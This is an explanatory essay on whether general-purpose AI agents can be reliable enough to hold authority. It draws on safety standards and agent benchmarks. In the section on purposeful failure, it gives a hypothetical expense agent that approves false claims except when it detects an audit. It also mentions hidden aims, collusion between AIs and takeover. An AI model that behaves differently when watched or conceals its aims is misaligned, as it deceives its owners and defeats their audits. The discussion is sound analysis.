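# Can general-purpose AI be made reliable enough for positions of authority?

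## What is the disagreement about?

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal, works out steps toward it and carries them out, for instance by sending messages or spending money. Most automation people already rely on is narrow. A lift controller or a spam filter does one job, and its makers can write down what it should do. General-purpose agents, which companies build on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text), accept almost any request a person can put into words.

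Engineers disagree about whether general-purpose AI systems can ever be reliable enough to be given authority, which is the power to take consequential actions, such as steering a bus or approving expenses, without a person approving each one. Reliability is how dependably a system does what people require of it, over repeated runs and a stated range of conditions. Some engineers hold that general systems will fail in ways nobody can foresee or trace, and that only narrow systems made of small, checkable parts should have authority. Others expect general systems to match and then surpass narrow ones, and expect people to trust general systems once those systems fail less often than people do. An exchange between Liron Shapira, who now hosts the programme *Doom Debates*, and a computer engineer sets out both positions plainly.

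### The analogy with the computer chip

Shapira posted *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* on the forum LessWrong on 20 December 2023 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). He calls an AI goal-complete if it can take any goal as input and "outputs actions to effectively steer the future toward that goal". He compares this to Turing-completeness, the property of a machine that can run any program, given enough time and memory. Early arcade games lacked this property. The circuit board of the 1976 game Breakout, for example, was wired only to play Breakout. Manufacturers later stopped designing a new circuit for each game and put the rules into software on a general chip. Software on general chips then spread to products that need almost no computing. A microwave oven has a chip that could run any program, but it runs one small program that counts down the minutes.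 An electric toothbrush now has the same basic architecture as the computer that guided the Apollo moon lander.

Shapira's explanation is that games, word processors and ovens all turned out to involve the same activity, processing information, which older devices did clumsily. He thinks steering events toward a wanted outcome is another such activity, and that today's tools do it clumsily too. He therefore expects AI to converge on a general engine that can pursue any goal, much as electronics converged on a chip that can run any program. He cites the human brain, which natural selection produced without planning, as a sign that this design is easy to reach. He described GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as the furthest step so far, but did not claim that the AI of 2023 had reached that point.

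One commenter, Razied, challenged the definition of goal-completeness using the "no free lunch" theorems for optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. If a goal is a function to maximise, and every possible function is equally likely, then no method does better on average than blind search, so a superintelligence scores no higher across all goals than a generator of random actions. Shapira answered that the same strictness would undermine the concept of Turing-completeness, since most possible programs print near-random strings of digits too long for any real computer to produce. Steven Byrnes's *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* (2022) and Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* give a better reply. They point out that the theorems concern functions chosen as if by rolling dice, whereas the actual universe is orderly, and people plan successfully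 in it. Part of Razied's objection still holds. A machine that tries random actions for long enough will eventually reach its goal, so the definition depends heavily on the word "effectively", and Shapira conceded that a very slow or weak optimiser is a degenerate case. Goal-completeness is thus a matter of degree, and should be judged on goals that people might actually set.

### The engineer's reply

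The analogy is about what designers will converge on, and it doesn't address how often the result will break down. A commenter under Shapira's post addressed that question. The commenter was a computer engineer whose work had ranged from microcontrollers (small chips that run a single device) to AI accelerators. The argument below is combined from several of the engineer's comments.

1. General chips took over because logic gates, the tiny switches inside them, were already cheap and reliable. A general chip does a lot of work that its job does not need, and it gets the job done anyway. With less reliable gates, designers would have kept their circuits short, as they did in analogue electronics.
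2. AI has no such foundation yet. Current models are unreliable even without a goal to pursue, and prototypes and product tests would expose this at once.
3. A goal-complete AI, as people who fear it usually picture it, has far more computing power than its task needs. The surplus gives it room for hidden aims and for plans that involve other AIs.
4. It can also think over time. Most narrow products cannot: a common self-driving design, for example, judges the road frame by frame and keeps only a little structured data from the frame before.
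5. Surplus computing power and continuing thought make a system non-deterministic (the same visible input can lead to different behaviour) and hard to debug. After a bus crash, the relevant input would include every thought that the AI was having at the time, and nobody could establish the cause.
6. Such a system will therefore do measurably worse than a narrow one when its makers benchmark the product.
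7. Competent engineers will not give it authority. They will cut the general model down to a narrow one by distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it), restricting its inputs and freezing its weights, and they will add limits outside the AI, as the designer of one water heater did with a thermal fuse.

Arithmetic supports the point about gates. If a circuit needs all of its n parts to work, and each works with probability p independently of the others, the whole circuit works with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.999, a circuit of ten parts works about 99 per cent of the time, and one of a thousand parts about 37 per cent. At p = 0.999999999, a circuit of a thousand parts still works about 99.9999 per cent of the time. Using a thousand parts where ten would do therefore loses little reliability only if the parts are of the better kind. The same multiplication applies to a long chain of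 reasoning, provided that the mistakes are independent and nothing later in the chain corrects them. One of the disputes is whether a general AI would correct its own mistakes.

The engineer drew two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. In the opening comment, the engineer would withhold authority only "until the AI is measurably more reliable", a threshold that better AI could cross. In a later comment, the engineer wrote of systems with surplus computing power or continuing thought, "It will start unreliable and forever be unreliable". The engineer based both conclusions on professional experience, citing SpaceX's flight electronics as a model of good practice and describing choosing a microcontroller wherever possible over a five-dollar Raspberry Pi, a small computer that runs a full operating system, because the microcontroller is simpler and more reliable. This is good evidence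 about how careful engineers choose between two parts that can both do the job. It is much weaker evidence that the more complex systems will always be unreliable, since for some jobs there may be no simple part to choose.

### Shapira's answers

Shapira expected that wherever a narrow system is reliable, such as a Go program or a self-driving car, a goal-complete one would be "equally reliable, or more so". He argued by analogy with chips. A board made for one game and a general chip both owe their reliability to the same electronic components, he said, so changing from the board to the chip barely reduces reliability and often improves it. Developers find a program easier to get right than a complex circuit, and software can monitor and correct itself. He thought that Google's search engine, for example, would probably stay up if every employee took a week off while natural disasters shut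 down several data centres. He granted that the analogy would fail if some component specific to goal-complete AI proved unreliable, but saw no reason to expect one. He also doubted the picture of a huge machine with room for secret plans, because he expects goal-complete AI eventually to be a compact program that fits on a laptop.

Seeing no reason to expect an unreliable component is weak evidence that none exists, and the neural network is an obvious candidate. Designers assemble a chip from gates whose behaviour they know, but developers train a neural network without specifying its inner workings piece by piece. Yet Go programs and self-driving cars also contain trained networks, so this worry applies to Shapira's narrow examples as much as to general agents. To win the argument, the engineer must also show that generality itself, with the surplus computing power and continuing thought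 that come with it, reduces reliability, and measurements can provide evidence on this.

They are less help with the question about the bus. The engineer asked whether people would really trust an AI to drive one if it crashed less than humans do but nobody could explain the crashes it had. Shapira said yes, and that it would also outperform narrower AIs. Here the two disagree about what makes trust reasonable. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference on the subject, gives two definitions of dependability that happen to match the two sides. In the original definition, a dependable system delivers service "that can justifiably be trusted". In the alternate one, it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The engineer thinks justified trust requires knowing why a crash happened,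 while Shapira thinks a low enough crash rate is sufficient.

Shapira's answer about the bus is a forecast of what people would do, not a recommendation to put such an AI in charge. He remarked in the same thread that if goal-complete AI existed we would probably all be dead, and set this aside only for the sake of the hypothetical. In most of the futures he imagines, humans lose power to a single AI, or a small group of them, that rapidly improves itself, and he counts himself among the people calling for a pause. In June 2026 he still argued, in the debate *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, that AI will likely drive humanity to extinction. The engineer is more hopeful in this respect, and thinks builders can design around an AI that intends betrayal, as long as they can stop it from colluding with other AIs or can physically limit what it reaches.

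### What counts as a failure

Both men's claims depend on words that engineers use more exactly than people did in the thread. Suppose a company lets a program approve travel expenses, and the programmer forgot that German receipts use a comma where British ones use a decimal point. That oversight leaves a fault in the program, which lies dormant until somebody files a receipt from Berlin for 48,50 euros and the program records 4,850. Avižienis and colleagues call the wrong figure inside the program an error. If the program then pays out 4,850 euros, that is a failure, because the service has departed from what it should be. Many errors never lead to a failure; a clerk may correct the figure before any money moves.

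Avižienis and colleagues add that most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive". They become active only under rare combinations of the program's internal state and incoming requests, so they are very hard to reproduce. The engineer who complains about an AI's passing thoughts is therefore describing an extreme case of a problem that ordinary software already has.

Accuracy is the share of claims that the expense program gets right. Two programs might each get 98 per cent right, while one always mishandles taxi receipts and the other mishandles a different 2 per cent on every run. The company can send taxi receipts to a clerk, but it can't do this when the mistakes fall on different claims each time. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions.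 If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the crash doesn't count as a brake failure, because the brakes weren't used under the conditions they were specified for. Without requirements, no behaviour could count as a failure. The makers of a narrow system can write its requirements once, but a goal-complete AI gets a new requirement with each goal. Before anyone can measure its reliability, they have to decide which goals and conditions the figure should cover.

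Safety is separate from reliability. Leveson defines it as the absence of accidents, meaning events with unplanned and unacceptable losses. The expense program could follow its rules perfectly and still pay for a fraud, because an employee had split one forbidden purchase into ten permitted ones. If it broke down every afternoon and passed its claims to a clerk, it would be unreliable but safe. In Leveson's example of the Mars Polar Lander, the legs gave off a spurious signal as they unfolded, which was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, as its requirements specified. The spacecraft crashed although no component had failed. Building a system from small parts and testing each one does not rule out accidents of this sort.

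Failures also differ in their causes, and the cause affects how far anyone can trust a failure rate. Random failures come from hardware that degrades, such as the disk that the expense program runs on. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses "random" only in this sense, and Peter Ladkin's *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018) sums it up as "your kit breaks". Nobody can tell when a particular disk will fail, but the failure rate across many disks is predictable. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains that the rate can be steady during a component's useful life and vary while the component is new or wearing out.

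Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014), following the standard, defines systematic failures as those "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes them. The failure caused by the misplaced comma is systematic, because restarting the program does not help and another German receipt will bring the failure back. According to the notes to the standard that Ladkin quotes, nobody can accurately estimate the rate of such failures, because the events that trigger them are hard to predict. In the example, the rate depends on how many employees travel to Germany. A language model's mistakes also count as systematic, even if it answers differently on each run, because the standard classes every failure other than a hardware breakdown as systematic. A rate that the company measured on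 last year's claims may not hold for next year's.

A purposeful failure occurs when the AI pursues something other than what its owners asked for. For example, training might leave the expense program with the aim of pleasing claimants, so that it approves false claims except when it detects an audit. The engineer would call this betrayal. Under IEC 61508 it would be a systematic failure, and the closest category in the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues is the malicious fault, such as a logic bomb, which a person plants on purpose. For measuring reliability, the important difference is that a purposeful failure can depend on whether somebody is looking. A worn disk is as likely to fail during an audit as after it, but an AI with aims of its own might behave well throughout its tests, so a clean record is weaker evidence against this kind of failure.

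### What today's agents can show

No existing system is goal-complete in the full sense, but today's general-purpose agents come nearest. They bring far more computing power to many tasks than those tasks require, and many of them work through long chains of reasoning that they carry from one step to the next. The engineer blames these features for failures that nobody can predict or trace, so the agents' record is direct evidence on whether the features and the failures occur together. It is also a test of the engineer's forecast that other engineers would withhold authority until the measurements were good enough.

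Applying the result to future systems also requires assuming that today's failures come from generality and will not disappear as models improve. If agents fail often, Shapira can repeat his 2023 claim that AI has not yet converged on its final form. If failures become rare, the engineer can object that the record covers only the conditions agents have met so far, and that a purposeful failure might not appear in it. A trend across several generations of models is more informative than any single score, because the engineer's strongest claim was that such systems would stay unreliable forever.

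## How reliable must a system be before it is given authority?

The engineer who answered Shapira would withhold authority from an AI until it was measurably more reliable, but gave no figure. Industries that already let machines do dangerous work set numerical limits on how often those machines may fail, with stricter limits where a failure would cause more harm.

### Setting a target

IEC (2004), the commission that publishes the IEC 61508 standard, explains the method with a machine whose blade spins under a hinged cover. Before they design anything, the engineers must work out what has to happen to keep the operator safe and how dependably it has to happen. When someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. A failure might bruise the operator or take off a hand, and the operator might lift the cover many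 times a day or less than once a month. The worse the injury and the more often people face the hazard, the smaller the chance of failure has to be.

Aviation regulators apply the same rule to aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) ranks failures by their effects. A major failure, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). A hazardous failure, which could kill a small number of people, may occur about once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷). A catastrophic failure, which kills two or more people and usually destroys the aircraft, may occur no more than about once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹), or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

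That last figure came from accident statistics. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, roughly a tenth of all accidents, and the aim became fewer than one. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing one accident in 10 million hours among them gives one in a billion hours for each. The target therefore applies to each failure condition, and the aircraft as a whole has a looser one. Although the target looks absolute, it was set relative to aviation's past record, which it was meant to improve on.

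### The four levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Each level has two bands of failure figures. Engineers judge a system that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown at a chemical plant, by the chance that it fails when needed, and a system that acts often or all the time by its dangerous failures per hour. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the line between the two kinds of system at one demand a year. The per-demand bands below come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), an industry group's training document, and the per-hour bands come from itemis, a software company.

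| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns agree at about one demand a year. A shutdown system that fails once in 10,000 demands would then fail once in 10,000 years, which is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. The columns diverge at higher rates of demand, so a figure without its unit can mislead. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives level 4 as a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵, with no unit. That is stricter than level 4 requires if it is measured per demand, but only enough for level 1 if it is measured per hour.

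Engineers usually calculate these figures from the failure rates of individual parts. The 61508 Association works through the example of a system that closes valves when pressure rises too high. Three sensors vote on the pressure, duplicated electronics process the result, and either of two valves can stop the flow. In the first calculation, the system fails about 1.3 times in 1,000 demands and so cuts the risk 777-fold, which puts it in level 2. The association then assumes that more of the sensor failures share a cause, and that yearly tests find only 90 per cent of hidden sensor faults and 85 per cent of hidden valve faults. With these assumptions, the same equipment cuts the risk only 295-fold.

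In the first calculation, the electronics that make the decision contribute about 0.15 per cent of the total chance of failure. They look almost perfect because the calculation counts only random hardware failures, not systematic ones. As itemis notes, the standard deals with systematic failures separately, by setting rules for the development process at each level. Since an AI's mistakes are systematic, a company could run its model on level 4 hardware and still know almost nothing about how often the model would make a dangerous decision.

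### One error a day

Suppose an agent decides 1,000 expense claims a day and gets 99.9 per cent of them right. It makes one error a day on average. If the errors are independent, about 37 per cent of days have no errors. Whether this is good enough depends on the consequences of the errors.

If an agent that handles expense claims makes one error each working day, and the typical error overpays a lunch by 20 euros, the company loses 5,000 euros over a year of 250 working days and can recover most of it from later payments. If one error in a hundred instead sends 50,000 euros to a fraudster who empties the account, the company loses that sum two or three times a year, or 125,000 euros a year on average, although the agent's accuracy has not changed. Errors also differ in how easily people notice them. An employee whose valid claim the agent rejects will complain, but one who receives too much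 may keep quiet.

Rabanser and colleagues build this distinction into their measure of an agent's safety, which multiplies the chance that the agent breaks a rule by the expected severity of the breach. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent.

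The company can also reduce the possible harm without changing the error rate. If a person reviews every claim above 500 euros, no single wrong approval can cost more than 500 euros, and 99.9 per cent reliability may be ample. The same model would need a far better record to control the company's bank transfers. For a system that does both kinds of job, the IEC explains that IEC 61508 applies the strictest level any function needs to the entire system, unless the functions are sufficiently independent. This is a disadvantage of generality, because a single agent that approves lunches and opens valves would have to meet the standard for valves throughout.

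### No worse than a person

Shapira expects people to trust an AI once it fails less often than they do. That standard depends on the human error rate, which varies a great deal between jobs. *National Observational Study of Prescription Dispensing Accuracy and Safety in 50 Pharmacies* (Flynn, Barker and Carnahan, 2003) found 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions in the United States, an accuracy of 98.3 per cent. The researchers judged five of the errors clinically important, which is about one for every 900 prescriptions. Clerks as accurate as these pharmacies would make about 17 mistakes in 1,000 expense claims, compared with the agent's one.

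*National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (Lehman et al., 2017) analysed about 1.7 million examinations. Radiologists flagged 87 per cent of the cancers that came to light within a year and correctly cleared 89 per cent of the women without cancer. A single accuracy figure would combine missed cancers and false alarms, which harm patients in different ways.

Safety engineers already expect low reliability from people in some roles. HSE says that when a plant's safety depends on an operator responding correctly to an alarm, designers typically assume the operator will fail one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may claim one in a hundred at best. These figures are planning assumptions, not measurements from a particular plant. A machine that matched the one-in-a-hundred figure would reach the top of level 1.

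The main argument for holding AI to the human standard is that people, with their own error rates, will keep doing the job until AI is allowed to. If an AI made half as many dispensing errors as pharmacy staff, and its errors were no more harmful, keeping it out until it met aviation's target would expose patients to twice as many errors in the meantime. Pharmacists and radiologists would also fail a target such as one dangerous failure in a billion hours, and nobody proposes closing pharmacies and screening clinics for that reason. Comparing AI with people is also easier to check than a vague demand for safety.

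One difficulty is choosing which humans to compare the AI with. An average includes beginners and people at the end of a long shift, so an AI could beat the average and still be worse than the specialist it replaces. Driving raises the same problem, because the overall crash rate includes drunk and distracted drivers.

An AI that fails at the same rate as people can also do more harm. A cheap agent may handle a hundred times as many decisions as the people it replaces, and would then make a hundred times as many mistakes. A clerk who misapplies a rule affects only the claims that clerk handles, whereas a model that misapplies it can affect claims at every company that uses it on the same day. Organisations have designed their checks to catch the mistakes people usually make, and those checks may miss an AI's mistakes.

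A pharmacist who makes a mistake can explain what went wrong, retrain or lose a licence. Nobody can usefully punish a model, so responsibility for its failures has to fall on the people and companies that build or use it. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, unless the maker rebuts the presumption. The maker of the engineer's bus might then have to pay for a crash that nobody could explain. Compensation would not give passengers the explanation that the engineer wants, but it would give makers a financial reason to want one too.

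These objections to using human performance as the standard are strongest where one mistake can do great or irreversible harm. When mistakes are scattered and recoverable, such as small overpayments, a lower error rate than the clerks' is a good reason to let the agent decide. An absolute limit on the worst failures is a better test for an aircraft or a nationwide payment system, because a comparison with one careful employee leaves out the harm that identical copies of the agent could do together.

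### What certifiers want besides a number

Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer that calculates a failure rate of one in a billion must also show that no single failure can lead to a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or matter only under extremely rare conditions. A trained model with sole control of an aircraft would be hard to approve under this rule, even with an excellent record, because one wrong output could cause a catastrophe. The manufacturer would need to show that something other than the model would prevent that.

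The FAA also generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as showing that a catastrophe is improbable enough. The applicant has to justify the assumptions and data behind it, and consider how the crew would notice and respond to a failure. Exhaustive testing may reveal the design errors in simple equipment, but complex equipment can have too many possible states to test them all. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for getting requirements, design and implementation right, with more rigour where failure would do more harm. The amount of testing needed to show that a system meets the numerical targets is a separate and severe problem.

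In *Functional Safety* (2026), Lundteigen, an engineering professor in Norway, describes similar demands under the safety standard IEC 61508. A safety function needs enough spare hardware to survive faults, and its makers must avoid and correct systematic faults. After installation, its operators must keep collecting failure data, and replace equipment or test it more often if it proves less reliable than the design assumed. They must also provide other protection whenever the function is out of service. A system that scores well in tests before launch has met only some of these demands.

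Engineers once had doubts about ordinary software much like today's doubts about AI. Lundteigen explains that until the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays to make decisions. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists objected that software was less transparent, that its faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them, and that later changes could add new ones. Industry then spent years developing methods for using software safely, and the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. Software also offered benefits that relays could not, including better fault detection and safety logic for much larger plants.

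This history counts against the engineer's claim that a system with surplus computing power will never become reliable, since a microcontroller is far more complicated than a relay. But software won approval because engineers found ways to specify, inspect and test programs. Shapira's side would need equivalent methods for trained models, and the ones that worked for programs do not transfer easily.

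### From requirement to code to test

Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard that RTCA published in 2011, a team starts with what the aircraft needs, for instance that the flaps must not extend above a certain speed. The team writes requirements for the software, then refines them until a programmer can write code directly from them. It links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can then check which requirement any part of the code serves. If it serves none, the team must remove or justify it.

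The team also measures which parts of the code its tests have run. For the most critical software, it must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if flaps extend only when the pilot moves the lever and the speed is low enough, the tests must show that changing either the lever or the speed alone can change whether the flaps extend. Confidence in the finished software comes from the chain of evidence, and DO-178C does not assign the software a failure rate.

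A neural network breaks this chain in the middle. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and there may be billions of them. No engineer wrote a requirement for any of them. Nor can a team break "recognise a runway in fog" down into instructions for a programmer; the network learns the task from training examples instead. The code that runs the network consists largely of routine multiplications and additions, and a few inputs may exercise all of it. The network could therefore pass every test of code coverage and still mistake a road for a runway.

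This gap in the evidence doesn't show that networks are unreliable. A network may recognise runways far better than any program people could write by hand. Narrow networks, including the distilled models the engineer prefers, have the same gap.

Regulators and standards bodies have therefore been writing other rules. In 2024 EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In it, EASA asks developers for evidence about the training data, the learning process and the trained model, and assumes that the model stops learning before approval. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed rules for trustworthy AI. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been working on a joint process, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, for models trained before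 installation.

ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles' electronics. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires the maker to argue, with evidence, that the product is safe, but it does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark.

None of these documents provides for approving a general-purpose agent to do whatever its users might ask. The aviation work starts from a defined function and defined operating conditions, which an open-ended agent lacks. UL 4600 is more permissive. A maker could in principle use a general model to drive a car, but the safety argument would have to cover that car in the conditions where it operates. A general model is most likely to be approved if its weights are frozen and its job is narrowly limited. The engineer recommended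 much the same, though a general model limited in this way need not be small.

### Safety cases and legal duties

UL 4600 requires a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". For the expenses agent, the company's main claim might be that no mistake can cost more than 500 euros, supported by evidence that the spending limit works, that the agent can't change it, and that nobody can get round it by splitting a large expense claim into small ones. A reader can challenge each step of this argument, whereas a figure of 99.9 per cent doesn't show which assumption might be wrong. A safety case also applies only to its own context, so a sound case for approving expenses is no evidence that the same model can safely drive a bus.

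*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to companies that build the most capable models. These companies should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop (which includes training) or deploy. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before the training runs that produce such models. At that stage the new model doesn't exist yet, so its failure rate can't be measured, and the case would have to rely on evidence from earlier models and on the controls around the training run. The call is therefore more relevant to the danger of an AI that escapes control or pursues its own aims than to the daily reliability of an expenses agent.

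Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this. Software that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but an agent that only approves expenses probably would not.

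These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, so a provider will have to defend its own view of what level is appropriate.

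## How is the reliability of AI agents measured?

Most tests of AI agents run each task once and report accuracy. An agent that scores 90 per cent might fail the same tenth of tasks every time, in which case a company could give those tasks to a clerk. Or it might fail a random tenth each time, which nobody could pick out in advance. Running each task only once can't show which is true.

### Repeating each task

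Running every task several times does distinguish them, and researchers summarise the results with two figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on an agent's success over repeated attempts and pass^k as a lower bound on its consistent performance. Pass@k suits a programmer who asks for ten drafts and keeps one that works. Pass^k is more relevant to positions of authority, where an agent's decisions take effect without anyone first picking out the good ones.

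Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, and its attempts are independent. Its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97 per cent. Its pass^5, the chance that all five succeed, is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If another agent always completed the same 80 per cent of tasks and always failed the rest, both figures would be 80 per cent. The gap between the two figures therefore shows how much an agent's results vary from run to run.

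*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business workflows in areas such as retail, car insurance and IT support, and checked whether each agent left the company's records in the right state. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50 per cent of single attempts and had a pass^20 of 47.53 per cent. Kimi-K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, was about 9 points lower on single attempts, at 57.37 per cent, but about 30 points lower on pass^20, at 17.60 per cent.

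These figures also show that the failures were spread unevenly across workflows. If Opus 5 had a 66.5 per cent chance of success on every workflow, all twenty attempts at a workflow would have succeeded only about 0.03 per cent of the time. It must have completed roughly half the workflows almost every time. A company that could identify those workflows in advance could give the agent authority over them, even though its overall accuracy looks poor.

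Pass^k is still an average, so it may not change if an update fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others, even though the company now has to send different tasks to its clerks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* therefore compares versions of an agent task by task. Repeating a task in identical conditions also doesn't show how an agent performs when conditions change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tests this for question answering by varying the wording. It compares the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording with the share it gets right in all of them.

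### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure reliability more broadly. They surveyed how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge their systems and found four recurring concerns, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They divided these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
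|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Runs use the same types of action in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Runs take their actions in a similar order |
| Consistency | Resources | Runs use similar amounts of time, money and computing |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
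| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy holds up when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Successes come with higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence is close to the outcome, task by task |
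| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | Broken rules do little damage |

The researchers score outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task, and then average the scores over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because the researchers wanted to separate reliability from capability. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and an even split would score 0. For robustness, they divide accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy and cap the result at 1, so an agent that falls from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.75.

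The predictability metrics depend on the agent's stated confidence. To measure calibration, the researchers group tasks by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of tasks that succeeded. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, with larger groups given more weight. An expenses agent that states 90 per cent confidence in every decision and gets 90 per cent of them right is perfectly calibrated, but the company can't use its confidence to choose which decisions to check.

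Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. An agent that assigned confidence at random would score about 0.5. If an agent discriminates well, a company can let it act on the claims where its confidence is highest and send the others to a clerk, even if all its confidence figures are too high. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A failure at 0.9 confidence adds a penalty of 0.81 before averaging, and one at 0.3 confidence adds 0.09.

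The overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score alone standing for predictability.

The final version of the study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Each of GAIA's 165 tasks has a short factual answer, and finding it may take web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. People usually get more than 90 per cent right. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service. An agent talks to a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds, and it succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks,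 so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero. They then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword each task in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce. In further runs they made tools time out or return errors, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged whether agents had broken rules, for instance by skipping an identity check, and how serious each breach was.

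### How the agents scored

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, reports that two of the newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

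On the tracker's leaderboard, reliability improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than it looks from the raw scores. Accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but reliability has less room to improve because even the weakest agent scores 0.69. A fairer comparison is how far each agent falls short of a perfect score. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the failure rate drops by about three quarters, from 83 to 20 per cent, and the shortfall in reliability drops by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

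Consistency had little to do with accuracy. An agent with 27.6 per cent accuracy and one with 66.5 per cent both scored 0.69 for outcome consistency. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs, but did not test this. The formula also favours weak models, because failing nearly every time counts as consistent. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard scored 0.80, higher than most others.

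The agents tended to take the same types of action on each run but in different orders, which makes their work harder to audit. On GAIA, the time and computing power an agent used for the same task could also vary widely. Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on harder tasks, and for most models the cost of a run became less predictable as difficulty rose.

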